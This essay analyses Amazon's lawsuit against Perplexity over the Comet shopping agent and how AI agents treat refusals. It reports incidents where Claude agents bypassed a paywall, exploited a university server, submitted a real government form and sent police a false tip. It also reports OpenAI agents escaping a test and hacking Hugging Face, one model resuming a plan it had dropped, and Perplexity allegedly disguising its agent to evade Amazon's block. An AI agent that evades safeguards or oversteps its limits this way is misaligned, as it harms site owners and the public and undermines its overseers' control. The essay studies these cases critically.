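### Amazon's requests, block and letter

Most of what is known about the events of 2025 comes from Amazon's own letter and complaint, and no court has yet tried the case.

According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity had agreed to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's store unless the two companies settled on terms. In early August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent operating there. On August 4 it told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that AI agents had to act openly in the store and that Perplexity could not deploy Comet's agent there. Amazon says he replied that Comet wasn't "agentic", which contradicted Perplexity's own marketing.

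On August 19, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of private customer accounts. In a cease-and-desist letter sent on October 31, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around the barrier. Amazon also accused Perplexity of hiding the agent by misidentifying it as Google Chrome. Perplexity called Amazon's demand bullying, and Amazon sued on November 4.

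If Amazon's dates are right, Perplexity could hardly have mistaken the block for a technical fault or a spam filter, because Amazon had objected to this product 15 days earlier.

### Whom Amazon refused

Amazon has expressed its refusal in at least five ways, which differ in whom they address and what they cover.

| Refusal | Addressed to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Everyone who uses the site | AI agents inside customer accounts, and agents that don't identify themselves |
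| Message of August 4, 2025 | Perplexity | Comet's agent, anywhere in the store |
| Block of August 19, 2025 | Comet | Private customer accounts |
| robots.txt rules | Named crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | The pages that the file lists |
| Pop-up of September 2026 | Customers who send Meta's agent, Muse | Any AI agent that Amazon hasn't authorised |

According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the terms let an agent visit the public part of the site if it identifies itself. Under those terms alone, an agent could look up the price of the coffee filters but not order them from the customer's account. The August message to Perplexity was a broader refusal that barred Comet's agent from the entire store.

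Together, these amount to a refusal of a whole class of callers, with room for exceptions. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners. An agent from another company would therefore need its own agreement with Amazon.

The customer can still log in and buy her filters, but it is less clear whether Amazon has also refused her choice of tool. She may open the store in Chrome or Comet, and she may presumably use software that reads the page aloud if she can't see it. Perplexity's best argument is that the Assistant is one more tool of this kind. In its appeal brief, Perplexity said that an agent sent to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays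 Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, saying in a statement that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Advertising may well be part of why Amazon refused, but a shop is entitled to refuse for commercial reasons, just as a roofer can turn down small jobs because they don't pay.

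Amazon's best argument is that the customer controls her account but not the store. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the company's complaint: "Perplexity is not allowed to go where it has been expressly told it cannot." An Amazon spokesperson has since compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app stands between the restaurant and the diner, while Comet's user orders through her own Amazon account.

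A closer comparison is a woman who sends her assistant to a warehouse club with her membership card. The club can turn the assistant away and still welcome the member. The member's permission isn't enough, because only the club can grant entry. The comparison favours Amazon, but only because it treats the software as a visitor. If the software is more like a shopping trolley, the member is the only visitor.

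### How earlier cases treated letters and blocks

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids anyone to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization", or by going further into it than their authorisation allows. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, such as Amazon's servers. A company that sues must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Violations can also be crimes, so someone who ignores a refusal that counts under this law could be prosecuted.

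*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the closest precedent. Power ran a site that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against Power. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule: a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords, and continuing after the letter is unauthorised access. People who consent to robocalls can likewise withdraw their consent.

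The judges in *Power Ventures* gave the letter much more weight than the block, because the letter left no doubt that its recipient was being refused. They noted that getting around an address block would not be enough by itself, since a blocked visitor may never notice the block or may assume that somebody else who shares the address caused it.

In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a California district court had applied similar reasoning to pages that anyone could read. 3Taps copied classified ads from Craigslist and republished them. Craigslist sent the company a letter and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps kept copying through other addresses. The judge let the claim go ahead because the letter and the block together had withdrawn 3Taps' permission to visit the site, even though it remained open to everyone else. That result now looks doubtful for public pages, since the Ninth Circuit held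 in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that copying publicly available data isn't access "without authorization", but the doubt doesn't extend to accounts that require a password.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, thinks address blocks shouldn't carry much weight. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), he argues that a web page is open to everyone by default, and that a site closes it by checking who the visitor is, typically with a password. An address block doesn't check who the visitor is. A laptop gets a new address when its owner takes it from her home to a café, and anyone can get a new address in moments. Kerr therefore concludes that such a block only slows people down, and that getting around it doesn't make entry a trespass.

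This is a good argument about when to punish someone, but a block that is too weak a signal for a criminal court can still be enough to show an agent that it should stop. The signal's strength depends on what else the visitor knows. According to Amazon, Perplexity knew of the block and changed its product because of it. The change took less than a day, but the fact that it was easy isn't evidence that Amazon didn't mean what it had said.

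Kerr's essay helps Perplexity more on the question of permission. Amazon's block protected accounts behind a password, a kind of barrier he takes seriously, but he also argues that a person who uses an account on the account holder's behalf should count as authorised. By that test, the Assistant is authorised when it buys the filters the account holder asked for.

### The injunction and the appeal

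On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is in progress. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her central finding, that Comet enters the account "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Her finding applies the *Power Ventures* rule to an AI agent, which Jones Day says no court had done before.

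Her order was short, and the blog post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticised it for leaving out the new questions. These included whether to treat an agent like a browser or like a human assistant who has borrowed a login, and whether customers have their own interest in deciding who acts for them.

Judge Chesney delayed the injunction for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, March 17, 2026). At a June hearing, one of the appeal judges worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding an order that relied on such an old law (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

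On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside because it concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore didn't decide whether Amazon had authorised Perplexity. The court reasoned that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the CFAA applies to "whoever" does this, meaning a person or company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the data travelled between Amazon's servers and the customer's browser, the court reasoned that the customer had entered Amazon's computers, while Perplexity only received screenshots and sent instructions.

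The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had focused on authorisation and simply assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. They also applied the rule of lenity, by which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, a customer who used the Assistant might also have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

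They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had complained that the Assistant made shopping worse, but a customer who chooses to use it would blame the Assistant for a bad experience. They added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the customer may do very little. She types one sentence about coffee filters, and Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site. If a stranger on the phone told her where to click, she would still be using the site herself, because she would know about every click and could stop at any time. The more steps an agent takes without her attention, the less natural it is to say that she took them. The court left this argument open, and Ropes & Gray expects that greater autonomy or a different technical design could change the result.

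In comments that appear with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman thinks courts will now examine exactly what agent makers do for their users. At some point that nobody has yet defined, the maker becomes the one who acts. He expects high legal costs and inconsistent rulings until somebody defines that point.

### Persistence, disguise and permission

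Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) lists two separate accusations by Amazon against Perplexity: failing to disclose when Comet is shopping for someone, and refusing to stop when asked. Perplexity's defence is that the customer wanted the Assistant there.

By refusing to stop, Perplexity would have disregarded Amazon's refusal even if Comet had announced its agent on every visit. The accusation that Perplexity refused to stop also has the clearest evidence, if Amazon's account of the August conversation and the update is accurate.

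Disguise is a separate problem because a business can't refuse an agent it doesn't recognize. Health insurers face the same problem with AI callers that don't tell them what they are. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website, to show when a customer had switched on the Assistant. Amazon had said that such a label would let it block the Assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to add one.

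The Assistant has the customer's permission, unlike a thief with a stolen password, so she can't complain that it entered her account. Her permission doesn't settle whether Amazon can complain.

Judge Chesney's order rested on the distinction between the customer's permission and Amazon's. As ZwillGen, another law firm, explains, the Ninth Circuit's ruling instead depends on two findings: an AI agent isn't a person under the statute, and the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. The judges therefore didn't need to decide whether Perplexity ignored a valid refusal, whether the disguise mattered, or whether a customer's permission can override a shop's refusal. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the ruling because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. That argument addresses who is acting but doesn't settle whether that person should respect the refusal.

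An AI agent that has been told to stop therefore can't treat the ruling as permission to continue. The result also depended on which machine contacted Amazon. Suppose the homeowner's assistant runs on its maker's servers and logs in to her account at a trade directory after the directory has written to the maker refusing the assistant access. *Power Ventures* would probably still apply, because the maker's servers would be accessing the directory's. If the same assistant ran in her browser, the maker might not be liable under the CFAA. In both cases, the agent would be disregarding the directory's refusal.

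### Where the case stands in December 2026

No injunction now keeps Comet out of Amazon's store. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges (FindLaw, 2026), but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the company's own servers contradicted. Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on November 20 that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. The appeals court's point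 about tools would be no defence for anything that employees did on Amazon's site themselves, because an employee is a person.

The judge has since narrowed the amended suit. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on December 1 that Amazon can still pursue its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads. If the Assistant works differently on those devices, with Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon's directly, the appeals court's main reason for ruling against Amazon would no longer apply. The courts are not yet close to a final decision on whether Amazon's refusal bound Perplexity.

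### A refusal addressed to the customer

Amazon has also started addressing its refusals to customers. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms its users agree to. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. In a pop-up, Amazon told customers who sent Muse to shop there that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms they had accepted.

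Amazon's objections to Muse resemble those it made to Comet. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. If Meta is right, Amazon has one fewer reason to refuse, but the refusal stands until Amazon withdraws it.

The pop-up comes closest to refusing the customer's choice of tool. She may still buy anything she likes, but not through an agent that Amazon hasn't approved, and switching from Muse to Comet wouldn't help. Contract law gives such a refusal some force. LinkedIn lost its appeal against hiQ under the CFAA, but Ropes & Gray notes that a district court later found hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

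A customer is in a weaker position than a company with lawyers. Goldman worries that if sites add more barriers like this to their terms, people will take on serious legal risk by doing ordinary things online, because nobody checks the terms of every site before visiting. He also acknowledges that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and that the law could reasonably support them. A pop-up partly addresses the first worry, because the customer can see it while the agent is working and before she has bought anything, but only if the agent shows it to her. If Muse closes the pop-up and carries on, she may break a contract without knowing that anyone objected.

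## What AI agents do when refused, and what their developers instruct

How Muse responds to Amazon's pop-up depends on how Meta built and trained it. Anthropic has published some evidence about how its Claude agents behave in similar situations. Its October 9, 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes what Claude did on real websites, often after something had stopped it from finishing a task.

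### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic started reviewing transcripts of its evaluations in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic first searched for cybersecurity incidents. In September, it said it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. For the October report, it looked beyond cybersecurity.

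Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Ghaffary counts four types of behaviour in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Neither article gives the total number of cases, and a single test could produce several. In one evaluation, an unreleased model repeatedly submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

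Only some of the obstacles were refusals.

| What stood in Claude's way | Who put it there | Was it a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| An error in a university's analysis tool | Nobody | No, a fault |
| A practice form that didn't load, or that the model closed by accident | Nobody | No, a fault |
| An instruction to stop before the final submission | The people running the evaluation | No, an instruction |
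| A token or a fee in front of public data | Government agencies | Yes, of anyone without access |
| A length limit in Claude's web tools | Anthropic | Yes, of one kind of request |

A state agency charged for access to data, and Claude Mythos 5 found a way to query the database without paying. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed a case of this kind, where Claude obtained Georgia's aggregate voter counts. A fee like this is the closest match to the refusals that an AI caller meets. It blocks everyone who hasn't paid, so Claude could have told its user the price or looked for another source.

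In the state agency's case, Claude used an access token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. The token showed permission to look at the dashboard, not to take the paid data, even if one could argue that the agency had let Claude in by issuing it.

An agent can obey every refusal it meets and still do something that nobody allowed. When the university's tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the site's software to run the calculation on the university's server. The university hadn't refused anything, but this is much worse than redialling a roofer who said no. A visitor who gets an error message is free to try again later, but doesn't have permission to run commands on somebody else's computer.

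In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 met no obstacle. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in and sharing personal information, but they didn't mention forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was writing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. Even so, Claude behaved as though anything not prohibited was allowed. An assistant that treated refusals this way would send a text after being told not to call.

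Agents do sometimes stop. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an unreleased model broke off its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. But OpenAI has published a case in which a researcher told an internal model to drop a plan and the model agreed, then returned to it, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*. Uncertainty about the refusal's reach could not excuse this, because the refusal was explicit and came from the person in charge of the task.

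### Why a model works around an obstacle

Anthropic notes that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. It also found a cause in training, and the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations* reports that the company is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around tool restrictions, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking.

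In a simplified example of such an environment, a model earns one point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and some tasks can't be finished as given. If the model stops and reports the obstacle, it scores zero. If it tries a workaround that succeeds three times in ten, it scores 0.3 on average, so training favours trying the workaround over stopping.

Now suppose the developer adds a checker that deducts a point whenever it catches a workaround. If it catches half of all attempts, the average score falls to minus 0.2, and stopping becomes the better choice. If it catches only one in five, the average is still 0.1, and the workaround still scores better than stopping. The developer could also award points for honestly reporting that the task can't be done, which would help even when the checker misses many workarounds.

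A developer can't find the cause just by asking the model. The Russian news article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a model's explanations of its own actions don't reliably establish its motives. If the homeowner's assistant says "the line dropped, so I rang again", a recording of what the receptionist said is better evidence than the assistant's account.

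Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards reliably catch this behaviour. It has dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. It is extending its alignment training, which until now concentrated on coding, to web search and computer use, but says this may not be enough by itself.

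Anthropic also built tools to detect and block the kinds of action in the report. The tools blocked every reported case they were tried on, which is encouraging but not surprising, since they were meant for those cases. They run during most evaluations and most of Anthropic's own use of its agents. In the report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so the same safeguards may not apply when a homeowner sends Claude on an errand.

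*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises an earlier figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, which puts the circumvention of restrictions at less than 0.01% of completions, or fewer than one in 10,000. Most completions never involve a restriction, so a developer has to count the ones that do to judge how an agent treats refusals. If one in 1,000 does, a rate just under 0.01% would mean that the model got around nearly a tenth of the restrictions it met. If one in 100 does, the share would be closer to 1%.

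### How to treat a stranger's "no"

Developers also write down how their models should behave. A roofer who refuses the homeowner's assistant is neither its developer nor its user, so these rules could treat his refusal in three ways:

- As an instruction, it would bind the assistant in the way that its user's orders do.
- As information, it would tell the assistant that this route won't work, and leave it free to look for another.
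- As an interest, the roofer's wish to be left alone would count against another call even if that call would succeed.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, instructions come from a chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users, not from strangers. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that under the version of October 29, 2026, ChatGPT ignores instructions in web pages and documents by default. In one of the spec's examples, a user asks ChatGPT to apply the security rules on a company's internal wiki, and the page contains an order to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. ChatGPT should pause and ask, because an attacker may have altered the page.

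That default protects users from hijacked agents, but it may also lead agents to ignore real refusals, because "AI systems must not use this form" looks a lot like an instruction hidden in a web page. Obeying a false refusal does less harm than obeying a false command. An agent that obeys a false "don't contact us" misses out on a quote, while one that obeys a false order to hand out administrator rights gives away control of the company's systems. An agent can therefore reasonably heed a refusal on much weaker evidence than it would need to obey a command.

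An agent should still check that the refusal comes from the right party. A roofer can close his own form to AI systems, but a notice on his site telling agents not to contact his competitors isn't a refusal by him or by them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells ChatGPT to get an airline's $150 change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit to the user that it failed and ask whether they are willing to pay the fee.

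The airline gives a reason for its request-level refusal, and the user's "by any means" doesn't change what the airline will grant. ChatGPT treats the reply as information about what is possible, and its duty of honesty rules out the most obvious workaround, falsely claiming a bereavement. If the user really has lost a relative, mentioning it is a new request. Otherwise, calling again in the hope of reaching a more lenient employee would be a retry, even if everything said on the second call were true. The example tests honesty more than persistence, since lying would be wrong even if the airline had never refused.

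thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar complaint about many of the new examples, which in the blogger's view have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The same post picks out two changes that could matter after a refusal:

- GPT should not circumvent restrictions or prohibitions by delegating or by acting indirectly. If that includes a roofer's prohibition, the assistant can't hand the refused call to a second agent. But the note appears in a discussion of how GPT should follow its own instructions, so OpenAI may have had only those in mind.
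- Controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Repeated calls to a roofer are a side effect of getting a quote. A homeowner who says "keep ringing until they agree" may have switched off one of the protections he had.

Other rules in the spec cover the roofer. Minimising harm is one of its five values, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also added a principle about following relevant social norms. Most people would recognise a norm against ringing a tradesman five times after he has said no. These rules come closest to recognising that the roofer has an interest in having his refusal respected. They describe an aim, though, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully meet it.

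Claude's constitution, in the version Anthropic published in January 2026, covers strangers more directly. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build on it and from users. It treats instructions from anyone else, including other AI agents, as information, though it should still be considerate to whoever gave them. Anthropic also tells Claude that it is much better to report that a task is impossible than to subvert a safeguard. In most of the October cases, Claude did nearly the opposite. The constitution relies more on character than on rules, as thezvi notes, so Claude has to judge for itself how broadly a roofer's refusal applies.

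Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, a model should fail a task if completing it would require breaking the code, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that the model should regard any violation of the code as a failure.

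It isn't clear that this rule covers a roofer who says no, though it would be a good rule for refusals if his "no" counted as one of the code's rules. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the order of priority as the code, then the operator's policies, then the user's instructions. Models must also stay within their "authorized scope". The roofer's refusal narrows that scope if a business can decide what an agent may do with its own phone line or website, but not if the operator and the user alone decide the scope. Amazon and Perplexity are arguing over much the same point.

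Microsoft may still settle this. It hasn't trained any models on the draft, and it plans to publish a revised version that will guide development from 2027. According to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, the questions Microsoft asked the public include one about the effect of "multi-agent scenarios". An AI receptionist turning away an AI caller is one of the simplest of these.

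### When Claude ends a conversation

AI models also refuse people, and one developer has published how far one such refusal reaches. In August 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. The feature is for rare and extreme cases, such as persistent requests for sexual content involving minors or for information that could enable large-scale violence. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic instructed Claude not to end a conversation when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

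Ending a conversation closes only that conversation. The user can immediately start a new one from the same account, or edit one of her messages in the old one and continue from there in a new branch.

Ending a conversation is the narrowest kind of channel-level refusal, in the terms used for phone calls. It covers every further message in that thread, whatever the subject, and nothing outside it. Claude has usually already declined the request itself, probably more than once, and starting a new chat doesn't cancel that earlier refusal.

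| What the user does next | Does it disregard a refusal? |
|---|---|
| Opens a new chat about something else | No |
| Edits an earlier message to correct a misunderstanding | No |
| Opens a new chat and makes the same request in other words | Yes, the refusal of the request |
| Edits an earlier message until some wording works | Yes, the refusal of the request |

Anthropic may still object to some rephrasing even though it deliberately left users a way to edit and continue, because editing can clear up a misunderstanding. Claude might mistake a novelist or a researcher for someone planning an attack, and a clearer message gives it the information it lacked, much like repeating an answer that a call screener garbled. But if Claude understood the request the first time, rewording it is only a retry.

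The feature's narrow reach fits at least part of Anthropic's reason for it. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against answering such requests and a pattern of apparent distress when it tried. Ending the conversation stops that exchange but doesn't restrict the user's account, which would be necessary to keep her away altogether. When a user has asked Claude to end the chat, Claude hasn't refused her anything, and she can return with any request.

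### Giving up too early and carrying on too long

After the October report, a developer might reasonably want its agents to stop more often, but a tool that blocks workarounds can also block fair follow-ups. An assistant might want to email a firm whose receptionist said the phones had closed for the day, or resend a message to a greylisting server, which temporarily rejects the first attempt and accepts a later one. Anthropic tested its tools on cases they should have blocked, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often they stop an agent that is doing what the other side asked.

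Suppose a developer tests three assistants on 100 refusals and knows how far each one reaches. Some follow-up is fair in 60 cases, and in the other 40 the refusal covers everything the assistant could try.

| Assistant | Refusals it disregards | Fair follow-ups it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after every refusal | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 |
| Follows up after every refusal | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
| Judges the reach correctly nine times in ten | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |

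The third is plainly better than the other two, but the developer will find that out only if its tests include both kinds of refusal.

A missed follow-up is usually recoverable, but only if the assistant tells the homeowner exactly what the firm said. She can then read "closed until Monday" and decide in a few seconds what to do. A roofer who has stopped work to answer an unwanted call can't get the time back, and he never agreed to deal with the assistant. So when it is unclear how far a refusal reaches, it is better for the assistant to stop and ask the user, as OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do after the airline's refusal.

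People use assistants to avoid making these decisions themselves, so one that consults the homeowner after every busy signal may save her little effort. One solution is to agree on limits beforehand. In another of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books a business trip to London, and it may not exceed either, even in the user's interest. A homeowner could similarly allow one call and one email per firm. This would spare her most of the questions, though it wouldn't permit the assistant to send an email that the firm had refused.

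Developers also can't count on website owners to tell them when an agent goes too far, because the owners may see nothing unusual. The Philadelphia police, for example, received Claude's false tip on July 18 and marked it as spam. Anthropic found it 72 days later, while reading its own transcripts.
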